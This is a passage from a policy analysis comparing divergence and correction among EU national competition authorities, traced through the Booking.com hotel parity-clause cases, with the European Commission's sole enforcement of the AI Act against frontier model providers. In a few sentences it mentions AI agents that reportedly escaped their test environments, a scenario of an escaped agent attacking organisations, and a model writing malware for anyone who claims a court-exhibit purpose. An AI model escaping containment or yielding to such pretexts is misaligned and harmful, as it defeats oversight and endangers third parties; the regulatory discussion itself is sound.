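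The result looks worse than it should because it assumes that authorities make mistakes independently. In practice, they follow the same guidelines and judgments and discuss cases with one another, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. In the extreme case where they all copy one authority, all 27 are right 95% of the time and wrong the other 5%. Copying makes their decisions consistent without reducing the average number of wrong ones, which is still 1.35.

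The calculation also assumes that all the authorities are equally accurate. Suppose instead that 26 of them are right 97% of the time and the other is right only 43% of the time. The average is still 95%, but the probability that all 27 are right falls to about 19%. Suppose also that every mistake favours the company. If the case is assigned to an authority at random, the company gets off wrongly 5% of the time. If the company can choose, it goes to the weakest authority and gets off wrongly 57% of the time. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often companies get off wrongly when they can choose their authority.

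National authorities differ, at least in how active they are. In data protection, the German authorities issued 416 fines in 2024 and the Spanish authority 281, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each, according to *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026). Country size explains some of the difference. Under data protection law's one-stop shop, the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead in its cross-border cases. A company choosing a location therefore has a reason to look at such figures.

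Firms have less to gain from choosing their authority under competition law, because a lenient authority cannot clear a firm on behalf of the others. If three authorities independently examined a real infringement, and each had a 5% chance of missing it, all three would miss it only once in 8,000 cases. In practice the network prefers to give a case to one authority, which saves work but gives up most of this protection.

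Under the AI Act, frontier model providers cannot choose among national authorities, because only the Commission supervises them as providers. Makers of AI systems have a little more choice, for example over which notified body certifies a high-risk product or which country's regulatory sandbox they apply to join.

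## Where national competition decisions diverged

Divergence is hard to prove because two authorities rarely examine the same conduct. In one exception, several authorities examined the same clause in Booking.com's contracts with hotels. In April 2015 the French, Italian and Swedish authorities accepted a version of the clause that the German authority prohibited eight months later. The Court of Justice did not rule on it until 2024.

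### Wide and narrow price parity

Hotels pay Booking.com a commission on each reservation, averaging 10–15% of the room price according to a court press release reproduced in 4Hoteliers' *Berlin Court* (2025). Until mid-2015, Booking.com's contracts contained a "wide" parity clause that barred hotels from offering a lower price anywhere else. The "narrow" clause that replaced it only barred them from publishing a lower price on their own websites.

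Suppose a hotel charges €100 for a room on Booking.com and pays 15% commission, so it keeps €85. A new platform offers to take only 10%. The hotel could charge €95 there and keep €85.50, which would benefit both the hotel and its guests. The wide clause rules this out, so the new platform cannot use its low commission to attract travellers, and Booking.com has little reason to reduce its own.

The narrow clause allows the €95 price on the new platform. But the hotel must still show at least €100 on its own website, which would encourage guests to book through the platform instead of directly. Many hotels would rather charge the same price everywhere, in which case the narrow clause has much the same effect as the wide one.

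Booking.com argued that without the clauses, hotels would free-ride on its service. Travellers would find a hotel on the platform and then book more cheaply on the hotel's own website, leaving the platform unpaid. The authorities broadly agreed that the wide clause was harmful, but disagreed about whether the narrow clause preserved that harm or gave the platform reasonable protection.

### Two answers within a year

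National competition authorities in the EU had been investigating parity clauses since 2010, according to the *Report on the Monitoring Exercise*, a 2017 study by ten of them and the Commission. Germany's authority, the Bundeskartellamt, acted first against HRS, a large German platform. It prohibited HRS's wide parity clause in December 2013, and a Düsseldorf court upheld the decision in January 2015, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *HRS's 'best price' clauses violate German and European competition law* (2015).

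In April 2015 the French, Italian and Swedish authorities accepted Booking.com's commitment to replace its wide clause with the narrow one. This settlement with three authorities changed hotel contracts in all the member states, because Booking.com applied the change throughout the EU from July and its competitor Expedia followed in August.

In December 2015 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited the narrow clause too and gave Booking.com until the end of January to remove it in Germany. In *Narrow 'best price' clauses of Booking also anticompetitive*, it argued that a hotel has little incentive to cut its price on a platform if it must show a higher price on its own website, and that new platforms would still struggle to enter the market. Booking.com replied in a statement carried by Hospitality Net, *Booking.com Announces Intent to Appeal Bundeskartellamt Ruling*, that no other authority in Europe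 had prohibited narrow clauses, and named eleven that it said were satisfied with its changes.

Strictly speaking, the authorities had not contradicted each other, because accepting a commitment does not declare the remaining conduct lawful, and national authorities have no power to make such a declaration under EU competition law. But in practice, from February 2016 a hotel in Munich could advertise a lower price on its own website than on Booking.com, while a hotel in Stockholm could not. Market conditions did vary. HRS, for example, had been Germany's largest platform in 2013. But the Bundeskartellamt's argument about incentives would apply just as well in Sweden, so this looks like real divergence.

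After the German decision, Booking.com removed the clause in Germany but kept it elsewhere, rather than applying the strictest rule in every country. It did so because a contract, unlike a model's trained parameters, is easy to vary by country.

Some parliaments overrode their own authorities. France's Loi Macron voided all price parity clauses in August 2015, four months after the French authority had accepted the narrow clause. Austria, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland later passed similar laws, according to an article on JD Supra. EU law allows national laws that mainly pursue an aim other than protecting competition, and Austria put its ban in its law on unfair trading.

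The German courts also disagreed with each other. In June 2019 the Düsseldorf court quashed the prohibition of the narrow clause. Heinz (2019), in *Booking.com's „narrow“ MFN clauses now also permissible in Germany*, called the ruling a preliminary end to "a long saga of diverging enforcement". In May 2021 the Federal Court of Justice overturned it and restored the prohibition, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reported. The two courts had applied the same treaty article to the same clause and reached opposite results. Putting a single authority in charge would not prevent that kind of disagreement between courts.

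### What the authorities learned by comparing countries

By early 2016, Booking.com's narrow clause no longer applied in Germany, and France had banned price parity by law, but the clause still applied in most other countries. The ten national authorities and the Commission tried to measure the effect of these differences. They sent the same questionnaire to 16,000 hotels and received about 1,600 replies. They also questioned booking platforms, large hotel chains and price comparison sites, and collected room prices online. The study covered January 2013 to June 2016.

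The hotels' answers suggested that little had changed. Forty-seven percent did not know that Booking.com and Expedia had altered or dropped their clauses. Since the switch to narrow clauses, 79% had not varied their prices between platforms, often because they saw no reason to treat platforms differently. Ninety percent reported no change in their basic commission rate between July 2015 and June 2016, and only 3% had given a platform lower room prices in return for a lower commission.

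Price data from a comparison site were more encouraging. The authorities compared price changes where the rules had changed with price changes elsewhere over the same period. After the wide clauses ended, hotels' prices varied more between platforms in nine of the ten countries, although in France the researchers could not separate this from the effect of the new law. In Germany, prices varied still more after the narrow clause ended. However, in a separate check of platform websites, the room type or booking conditions also differed in about half of the cases where prices differed. Some of the apparent price competition may therefore have reflected differences in what was being sold, such as whether breakfast was included.

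The study also tested the free-riding argument. If travellers were using platforms only to search, the share of visitors who booked there should have fallen once the clauses were relaxed. Data from some platforms showed no such fall, and the results for France and Germany were similar to those elsewhere. Hotels also complied with the clauses less than the argument assumed. In the countries where the narrow clause still applied, 35% admitted charging less on their own websites, compared with 59% in France and Germany.

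These results are weak evidence for either side. Only about a tenth of the hotels replied, and chains were over-represented in some countries. Expedia still used its narrow clause in Germany, so German hotels were not free of parity clauses. The German prohibition had been in effect for only five months when the study period ended. The authorities agreed to keep the sector under review, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Online hotel booking platforms* (2017). Britain's CMA decided not to prioritise further investigation, as it explained in *Online travel agents*.

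### The 2024 ruling

The German courts never asked the Court of Justice what EU law required. According to the German Hotel Association's *Amsterdam District Court wants to decide factual and legal issues independently* (2026), which gives the hotels' side, Booking.com sued about 300 German hotels in Amsterdam in 2020, seeking a declaration that it had not broken competition law and owed them no damages. That case led the Amsterdam court to ask the Court of Justice whether the clauses could count as "ancillary restraints".

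An ancillary restraint is a restriction that falls outside the prohibition because a legitimate transaction could not work without it. For example, the seller of a bakery may have to promise not to open another across the street, since otherwise nobody would pay for the bakery's customer base. The restriction must be objectively necessary to the main transaction and proportionate to its purpose.

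On 19 September 2024 the Court held that neither the wide nor the narrow parity clause qualified in principle as an ancillary restraint. It accepted that booking platforms had a neutral or even positive effect on competition (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Online accommodation reservation platforms*, 2024). But nobody had established that the clauses were necessary to provide the service, and the narrow clause did not appear necessary to keep a platform economically viable.

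The ruling came almost nine years after the German prohibition and more than nine after the French, Italian and Swedish commitments. ChatGPT has been on the market for less than half that time. By then, the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law on very large platforms, had largely settled the matter for the future. It forbids designated "gatekeepers" to use parity clauses, and the Commission had designated Booking.com as one. The company dropped its clauses in 2024, according to *10,000 Hotels join HOTREC compensation claim against Booking over parity contract clauses* (Corry, 2026).

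The Court had also left it to the Amsterdam judges to define the market. Under the EU's block exemption for distribution agreements, a narrow clause is presumed lawful if the platform's market share is no more than 30%, as Wolters Kluwer's *Case C-264/23 Booking.com* explains. In the 2017 study, all booking platforms together accounted for 41% of the surveyed hotels' room sales in early 2016. Booking.com's share could therefore be below 30% if the market included every way of selling a room, but it would be far above 30% if the market included only platforms. According to the Wolters Kluwer piece, the broader definition is practically unthinkable, given earlier findings about the company's market power. If its share were above 30%, Booking.com could still argue that the clauses did enough good to qualify for an individual exemption.

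National courts still handle these issues differently. In December 2025 a Berlin court held Booking.com liable to 1,099 of 1,288 hotels for damage caused by the clauses. The judgment was not final and did not set the amount of damages. The Bundeskartellamt's final decision on the narrow clause bound the Berlin judges. The Amsterdam court, by contrast, decided in March 2026 to assess the facts and law for itself, and it wanted more work on how to define the market, according to MLex's *Dutch court orders more work on hoteliers' claim against Booking* (2026). Another claim in Amsterdam, by 18,135 European hotels, should have its first hearing in 2027, according to vimatisko.gr's *Booking.com* (2026). By then, the dispute over whether the old clauses were lawful will have lasted at least twelve years.

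### When the law allows countries to differ

In the booking case, authorities interpreted the same EU article. Countries can also differ deliberately, since Article 3(2) of Regulation 1/2003 lets them keep stricter rules on what a firm does on its own. France and Belgium, for example, have rules against abusing a trading partner's economic dependence, which can apply to a firm that does not dominate its market.

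Germany's section 19a, in force since January 2021, is aimed at large digital firms. The Bundeskartellamt first designates a firm as having "paramount significance for competition across markets". It can then prohibit specific practices, such as favouring the firm's own products, without proving dominance in the market concerned. It has used these powers to investigate Apple, Meta and Amazon, according to ICLE, a US research organisation generally sceptical of early intervention by competition authorities.

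ICLE argues that such laws fragment the EU market. A company may have to satisfy EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act and several national regimes over similar conduct, which multiplies its compliance costs and could lead to it being punished twice. ICLE cites the Bundeskartellamt's investigation, announced in June 2025, into how Amazon controls the prices that sellers charge on its marketplace. It considers the concern behind the investigation very close to the one behind the EU ban on parity clauses, since both involve protecting sellers' freedom to set prices.

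The same example also supports the other side. As ICLE acknowledges, the EU ban concerns the prices sellers charge on other platforms, while the German case concerns prices on Amazon itself. A seller free to charge less elsewhere could still lose most of its sales because Amazon had made its offer hard to find. If no EU rule clearly covers that, the German law fills a gap. National rules may also be quicker to use. EU antitrust investigations take about five years on average, and Google Shopping took more than seven, according to Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025).

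Nobody seems to have measured the cost of the fragmentation. The European Commission's *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment*, published in July 2025, records that countries are using stricter laws more often and that "some stakeholders" are concerned. Its two possible remedies are to extend the network's coordination to cover these laws or to end the current system. Coordination seems the better first step, because it would deal with duplicate investigations without removing national rules that may cover conduct that EU law does not.

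### The same infringement, different penalties

Because Regulation 1/2003 left penalties and most procedure to national law, authorities could also agree that a firm had broken the law and still treat it very differently. In Ireland, punishing a cartel required winning a criminal case, while in many other countries the authority could impose a fine itself. In Germany, several sausage makers escaped more than €200 million in cartel fines by reorganising their businesses so that the companies liable for the fines no longer existed.

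The ECN+ Directive of 2019 set minimum standards and protects authorities' independence. Every country must now set its maximum fine at no less than 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover, and a firm can no longer avoid a fine by reorganising. Using worldwide turnover is important for small countries. If a company earns €50 billion worldwide and €200 million in one country, a limit of 10% of worldwide turnover allows a fine of €5 billion, while 10% of national turnover would allow only €20 million.

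The Directive harmonised the maximum fine but not the fines that authorities impose. Booking.com paid no fine when it settled in France, Italy and Sweden, and the Bundeskartellamt prohibited its narrow clause without fining it. In July 2024 the Spanish authority fined the company €413 million for abusing a dominant position through its narrow clause and other conduct, so the clause does not explain the whole difference. But a company planning its conduct in 2015 could hardly have predicted penalties ranging from nothing to €413 million.

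### Did the disagreement teach the Commission anything?

Some divergence can be useful. If nobody yet knows what the right rule is, different countries can try different ones and the EU can adopt whichever works best. The booking case could support this view. National authorities were investigating parity clauses years before any EU rule specifically addressed them. If the Commission had handled the case alone and accepted Booking.com's offer in 2015, nobody would have tried removing the narrow clause while it continued elsewhere. By the time of the 2021 German judgment, the Commission was considering stricter control of parity clauses as part of the review of its distribution rules, as the law firm Linklaters noted.

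Current EU law combines the two approaches taken in 2015. It bars gatekeepers from using narrow clauses, as the Bundeskartellamt wanted, but generally allows platforms with small market shares to use them. This is arguably better than either original approach, because a small platform's clause does much less to protect high commissions.

But the evidence that the Commission learned this from the national cases rests mostly on timing. The joint study did not show that prohibiting the narrow clause worked better than allowing it. The Court of Justice decided the ancillary restraints question largely in the abstract, without examining in detail what had happened in each country. Germany's experience may have helped by showing that Booking.com could carry on business there without the clause. The legal arguments from the German case were probably more useful to the EU than the market data.

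The early disagreement had some value because it was reversible and the authorities tried to measure its effects. But after the 2017 study they had no plan or agreed date for choosing between the two approaches, and the split continued for another seven years. Most of the harm from the divergence came in this later period. Either hotels in many countries were subject to an unlawful clause, or the clause was lawful and Booking.com was wrongly barred from using it in Germany.

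National AI authorities could run better experiments on some products. For example, two authorities might test recruitment tools for bias by different methods, exchange results, and agree on one method after a year. Experimenting with the release of a frontier model would be much riskier, because nobody can withdraw published parameters, and once they had spread, no unaffected country would be left for comparison.

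## How the competition network corrects divergence

The hotel-booking split lasted as long as it did partly because the Commission had the power to end it but did not step in. Regulation 1/2003 provides several ways to correct a national authority, from commenting on a draft decision to taking the case away.

### One case from first notice to final decision

Suppose the Spanish competition authority suspects the two cement makers from the earlier example of dividing Spain and Portugal between them, and plans to search the Spanish firm's offices. Article 11 of *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (Council of the European Union, 2003) requires the authority to inform the Commission in writing before or without delay after this first formal step. The Commission and the Spanish authority may share the notice with the other national authorities, so the Portuguese authority can learn of the case.

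If the Spanish authority sees no effect on trade between member states and applies only Spanish law, it does not have to tell anyone. When an authority does give notice, it may come too late to be useful. In feedback summarised by the European Commission, national authorities said they wanted to coordinate before any of them had taken a first measure. They also asked to hear sooner about complaints made to the Commission, so that discussions about who should take a case could start earlier.

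The Portuguese authority may already have emails between the two firms. Article 12 lets authorities send each other evidence, including confidential material, and use it in their own cases. But the Spanish authority can use the emails only for the subject on which Portugal collected them, and essentially only to apply the EU competition rules. Article 12 also limits the use of shared evidence to punish individuals. For example, a country that imprisons cartel managers cannot do so using evidence from a country whose law has no similar penalty.

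These limits protect defendants, but they may leave an authority with information it cannot use. Some national authorities were also unsure whether they could share what they had learned from general studies of a sector. They asked for clearer rules on exchanging data with other kinds of regulator, such as data protection authorities.

The Spanish authority must send the Commission a summary of the case and its planned decision at least 30 days before it orders the firms to end their agreement or accepts commitments from them. It does not have to do this before closing the case without action. Under the Network Notice, authorities should tell each other when they close a case, but they are not asked to send a draft first. The Commission therefore has a chance to object if Spain is about to punish the cement makers on a mistaken theory, but not necessarily if Spain is about to close the case.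 In the oversight of frontier AI, wrongly closing a case would usually be the more dangerous mistake.

The Commission can comment on the draft, but it cannot amend or veto it. It can also put the case on the agenda of the Advisory Committee, where officials from all the national authorities meet. The committee may discuss a national case, but it may issue formal opinions only on the Commission's own draft decisions. The Commission must take "the utmost account" of those opinions. The national authorities and the Commission therefore check each other's work, which is an advantage over having a single supervisor.

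The comments are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well they work. Six of the lawyers interviewed by Steppe and colleagues wanted clearer rules at this stage, and said it could be unclear what the Commission does with the drafts it receives. In its evaluation, the Commission defended the secrecy because authorities would otherwise speak less openly, according to Linklaters' *Evaluating EU antitrust procedures* (2024). The hotel-booking case suggests that comments have limited force. Authorities have to send the Commission drafts of both commitment decisions and prohibitions, so it should have known about the French, Italian, Swedish and German decisions in advance, yet they still conflicted.

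An authority may have worked on a case for years before it sends its draft, so comments at that point are probably more likely to change its reasoning than its conclusion. Thirty days is not long to rethink a difficult case, though some national authorities found it rather long for simple settlements. They put more value on informal discussions before the draft. Article 11(5) lets them consult the Commission at any time, an option they described as perhaps underused.

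### The power to take a case away

Article 11(6) is the Commission's strongest tool. When the Commission opens its own proceedings, national authorities lose the power to apply the EU competition rules to the same case. If a national authority is already working on the case, the Commission must consult it first but does not need its consent.

The Regulation does not say when the Commission may do this. In the Network Notice, the Commission set its own limits. Once the initial period for allocating a case has passed, it will in principle take over only if:

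- authorities plan conflicting decisions in the same case;
- an authority plans a decision that obviously conflicts with settled case law;
- an authority is dragging out its proceedings;
- EU competition policy needs a Commission decision, particularly because a similar issue has come up in several countries; or
- the national authority does not object.

When the disagreement is about facts, such as how to define a market, the Commission intervenes only if the divergence is significant. It must explain its reasons for intervening to the network in writing. If it lets a national authority's properly notified draft decision go through, it will not normally adopt a conflicting decision later.

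The Commission's power to take over a case because of delay could be useful against a captured authority that opens a case and then stalls it. If the authority never opens a case, the Commission has nothing to take over, but it can still start its own investigation if it learns about the conduct.

A dispute in Slovakia showed the extent of this power. In April 2009 the Commission opened proceedings against Slovak Telekom, the former telephone monopoly, over rivals' access to its broadband network. That month, the Slovak competition authority confirmed a fine of about €17.5 million against the company for squeezing rivals' profit margins in telephone and dial-up internet services. Slovak Telekom argued that the authority had lost its power to act once the Commission stepped in.

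The Court of Justice disagreed in February 2021, in case C-857/19. It held that a national authority loses its power only if the two cases concern the same conduct, markets and period. Amazon later failed under the same test when it tried to have a single case in Brussels. Broadband and dial-up appeared to be separate markets, though the Court left the final check to the Slovak judges.

The judgment protects national authorities from losing a case whenever the Commission opens a related one. But it also prevents the Commission from using a narrow case to stop a national authority from making a bad decision about a neighbouring market, unless it widens its own investigation. A similar rule could cause problems for AI, because one flaw in a model may appear in recruitment, credit and medical products. If courts treated these as separate matters, taking over one case would leave the others with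 the national authorities.

### Why the Commission has not used it

The Commission had never used Article 11(6) to override a national authority, according to the 2024 overview *Cooperation between National Competition Authorities*. It seems never to have taken a case from an authority to stop that authority from reaching the wrong result. National authorities may still have given up cases to the Commission, because they automatically lose their power to act when it opens proceedings on the same conduct, even if they are glad to hand the case over.

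One explanation is that the Commission's power to step in is enough to make authorities adjust their drafts. The interviews with lawyers give this some support. About 9% of those who commented on the network complained of inconsistency between countries, and parity clauses were the only example they gave. That is a good record for a system that has produced well over a thousand national decisions. But lawyers are most likely to notice divergence when a large client faces several authorities over the same contract, as Booking.com did. Differences in how authorities treat separate local firms would attract much less attention.

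The other explanation is that using the power is too politically damaging. The Commission would have to tell an authority, in front of all the others, that it could not be trusted with its own case, yet the Commission relies on these authorities for most enforcement of EU competition law. The hotel-booking case fits this explanation better. Authorities were planning opposite decisions on the same clause, and the issue had come up in many countries, so the Commission had at least one ground for taking over. The Bundeskartellamt did not back down when the Commission threatened to do so, and the Commission did not carry out the threat.

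When the Commission takes over a case, it also has to investigate the case itself, usually for years, which it would not have to do if it were simply vetoing a national decision. It could easily prefer an imperfect national decision now to a better one of its own much later.

The threat of a take-over probably works against clear legal errors, where an authority would expect to lose the argument. It seems to work badly when the law is unsettled and each side has a reasonable case, which is when authorities are most likely to disagree. National authorities also told the Commission that the risk of a take-over can discourage them from putting resources into a case, so using the power more often could make this problem worse.

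### Binding decisions and the courts

The Commission can also settle a question by deciding a case itself. Under Article 16, national authorities and courts cannot contradict a Commission decision when they rule on the same agreement or practice. Courts must also avoid conflicting with a decision that the Commission is still considering, so a court may have to pause its own case.

This rule is strong but covers few cases, because the Commission adopts only about a dozen decisions a year. The rule is also weaker when the Commission accepts commitments, since the Commission then concludes only that it has no further grounds for action. In a 2017 case about Repsol's contracts with petrol stations, the Court of Justice held that a national court could still find an agreement unlawful after the Commission had accepted commitments on it.

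When courts disagree, the Commission can try to persuade the judges. Article 15 lets it send written observations to a national court when consistent application of the rules requires it and, if the court agrees, speak at a hearing. Judges can also ask for its opinion. National authorities thought the Commission seemed reluctant to intervene and wanted it to do so more often, especially in courts that rarely deal with EU competition law.

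The Commission can intervene only in cases it knows about. Member states must send it a copy of every written judgment that applies the EU competition rules, but national authorities said that this was not working as intended. In some countries it was unclear which body had to send the judgments. Even a copy sent promptly arrives after the court has ruled, so the Commission's observations can then help only on appeal.

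Only courts can refer questions to the Court of Justice. In 2005 the Court refused to answer questions from the Greek competition authority because it did not consider the authority a court. One of its reasons was that the Commission could take cases away from the authority under Article 11(6). An authority that is unsure about the law can therefore ask the Commission but not the Court of Justice.

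A firm that has settled with commitments has little reason to go to court, where the question could be raised. If someone else brings a case, the court can choose whether to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice, though a court of last resort generally must. In the hotel-booking case, this process took until 2024.

### Early warnings and remaining problems

After the hotel-booking cases, the network set up an early warning system so that other authorities can discuss a case that raises new issues before the authority handling it reaches a view. According to Linklaters, authorities sent 65 warnings between 2016 and the 2024 evaluation, about eight a year. The 27 countries' authorities have averaged about 71 decisions a year under EU competition law, so they appear to use the system for a small minority of cases.

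The number of warnings does not show how often an authority changed its approach after sending one. The only inconsistency the lawyers named began before the system existed, which is mildly encouraging. However, Linklaters notes that sharing a case with the whole network can put the investigation at risk, while keeping it quiet can cause coordination problems later. The evaluation did not resolve this difficulty.

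According to the evaluation, the network should avoid unnecessary parallel investigations. Of the lawyers who commented on the network, 7% were worried about these, and described companies facing several national authorities and then the Commission over the same alleged infringement. An early warning can alert authorities to such an overlap, but it does not oblige any of them to stop investigating.

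Many more lawyers complained about a lack of transparency. More than a third said it was often impossible to tell why a case had gone to a particular authority, and about a tenth suspected that non-legal considerations sometimes played a part. Overall, 53% were positive about how authorities allocated cases and cooperated, and 31% were negative. Outside lawyers were somewhat more positive (55%) than companies' own lawyers (46%).

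Lawyers who defend companies have an interest in making the authorities' discussions public, since they could then challenge what was said, but their argument still has merit. Confidentiality makes it easier for officials to admit doubts or criticise a colleague's draft, yet it would also hide a favour to a government that wanted a case dropped.

### The planned revision of the rules

The European Commission began consulting on changes to Regulation 1/2003 in July 2025. Most of the options in its call for evidence concern its own investigations. These options include orders to preserve data, a power to summon people for questioning and faster temporary measures.

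Only two of the listed options concern national authorities. One would extend the network's coordination to stricter national laws, and the other would end the system that allows those laws. Currently, the Bundeskartellamt does not have to send a draft when it acts under section 19a alone, because Article 11 covers only cases under the EU rules. None of the listed options would change the grounds for taking over a case or require authorities to send a draft before closing one. The Commission does intend to write recent case law, possibly including Slovak Telekom, into the Regulation.

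The consultation drew 82 submissions, 21 of them from national competition authorities, according to slides the European Commission presented to member states in November 2025. The authorities wanted to keep the stricter national laws. They were divided on extending coordination, though many welcomed it as long as it did not slow them down. The French, German and Austrian authorities were especially keen to keep their powers over firms that abuse smaller rivals without dominating a market, though authorities had made little use of these powers in recent years (Comte, 2025, *EU countries defend power to hit abusive companies that don't dominate market*).

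Authorities are likely to defend their own powers, so their support for the current system is not strong evidence that it works. The Dutch authority, by contrast, proposed that national authorities and the Commission form joint investigative teams and issue joint decisions, according to Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026). This would go further than either of the Commission's options, because authorities that sign the same decision cannot contradict each other. Joint decisions could be slow if every participant had to agree, but they might suit the few cases in which several authorities are investigating one company.

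The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). Bonini reported that competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said in February 2026 that the analysis of options would run until September. By early December the Commission did not appear to have published a proposal. Under its original timetable, the Council would adopt the new rules in 2027 or 2028, after consulting the European Parliament. The Council is made up of national ministers, so national governments will decide whether their own authorities should give up any powers.

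### What the network depends on

Authorities need a shared standard to correct each other's mistakes. When competition authorities began applying the EU rules in parallel in 2004, they had four decades of Commission decisions and court judgments to work from, so they could often recognise a mistaken draft decision. There were hardly any precedents for parity clauses on hotel platforms, and the network failed to make the authorities' approaches consistent. Most questions about frontier AI currently have few precedents, which makes them more like parity clauses than ordinary cartels.

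Authorities also need similar powers, though not identical ones. Some national authorities, for example, can question witnesses more freely than the Commission can. But each authority must be able to collect evidence, stop the conduct and impose a serious penalty, because giving a case to an authority that lacks these powers is much the same as dropping the case.

Consultation takes time, which competition authorities usually have. Thirty days is a small part of an investigation that lasts several years, but it would be far too long if an AI agent had escaped its test environment and was attacking other organisations. Competition law partly addresses this problem, because Article 11(4) does not require an authority to send a draft before ordering temporary measures. A network for AI would need a similar exception, so that an authority could act first and consult the others within days.

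Finally, a central authority must be able to step in when consultation fails. It needs to find out about the case in time, have the legal power to take it over and have enough staff to investigate it. National authorities have little reason to fear a takeover if they know the Commission is too busy to carry one out.

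## Who supervises frontier AI models in the EU today

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on models, including frontier models. Article 88 of the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce these rules and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the Act's references to it legally mean the Commission. National authorities therefore cannot open a case under these rules, whereas in competition law they can open one, though the Commission can take it over.

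Model providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can therefore enforce the rules first against the newest models, which are usually the most capable.

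### From a complaint to a fine

Suppose a small French firm sells a legal research assistant that runs on an American company's frontier model. The firm discovers that the model will write working malware for anyone who says it is for a court exhibit. Article 89 gives firms that build on a model the right to complain about its provider. The complaint must set out the facts, the rule at issue and why the firm thinks the provider broke it. The AI Office can also act on what it finds through its own monitoring. A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers if the authority needs this for its own work.

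A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to models in the systemic-risk category and, under Article 90, send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission does not have to investigate, but if it does, it must first inform the AI Board, where the member states sit.

The Commission would probably begin by asking the American company for documents. Under Article 91, it can request the records every provider must keep and any further information needed to judge compliance. The AI Office can hold informal talks first, which the Act calls a "structured dialogue". A formal request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that escaped from their tests.

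If the provider's documents are not enough, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test the model after consulting the Board. The AI Office can also run tests to investigate systemic risks, whether or not it suspects that the provider broke a rule. Competition authorities have no close equivalent. They mostly reconstruct what a company did from its emails and prices, whereas the AI Office can prompt the model and observe how it responds.

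Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Somewhat oddly, the article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, though a court would surely expect good evidence for such a drastic step. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

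The maximum fine under Article 101 of the AI Act is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, whereas under national competition laws it would be at least €5 billion. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure, but it must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

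### The rules on procedure

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under general EU product law, but the Act left most of the details to a later regulation. The Commission invited comments on a draft between 12 March and 9 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026), and adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, on 20 July. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

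Under the regulation, the Commission can request broad access to a model, including its source code, its trained parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do. This should make it harder for a company to work out what the Commission is looking for and fix only that. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the best-qualified testers, since many of them work for the companies.

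In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. A single supervisor with this power could act much faster than a network whose members have to consult each other. But Articles 88 to 94 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions about evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power, and the Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model.

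Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full file, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents even from them. CMS, commenting on the draft, pointed to the combination of broad access powers and "tightly structured defence rights". The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years.

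If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings with a formal decision. That decision is much closer to a clearance than a national competition authority's decision to drop a case, because nobody else can enforce the same rules. The Commission can reopen the case if, for example, the provider gave it misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

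### The code of practice as a shared yardstick

A single supervisor can still be inconsistent if it judges each company by a different standard. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but this could mean many things in practice. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a common way to show that they comply. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while X has signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta has not signed.

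Under the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), codes of practice have "limited legal effect", and signing one creates no presumption that a company meets its obligations. In competition law, by contrast, an agreement that satisfies a block exemption is lawful unless an authority withdraws the benefit. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding legal act. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. That opinion gives national governments some influence over the standard, even though their authorities do not apply it.

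The AI Office monitors whether signatories follow the code, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Comparisons will be hardest with Meta, which did not sign and has to show compliance in some other way. If the AI Office accepted less thorough testing from Meta than the code expects of Anthropic, oversight would be inconsistent even within a single authority. Outsiders might not notice, because much of the evidence would be confidential.

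### Which AI systems the AI Office supervises

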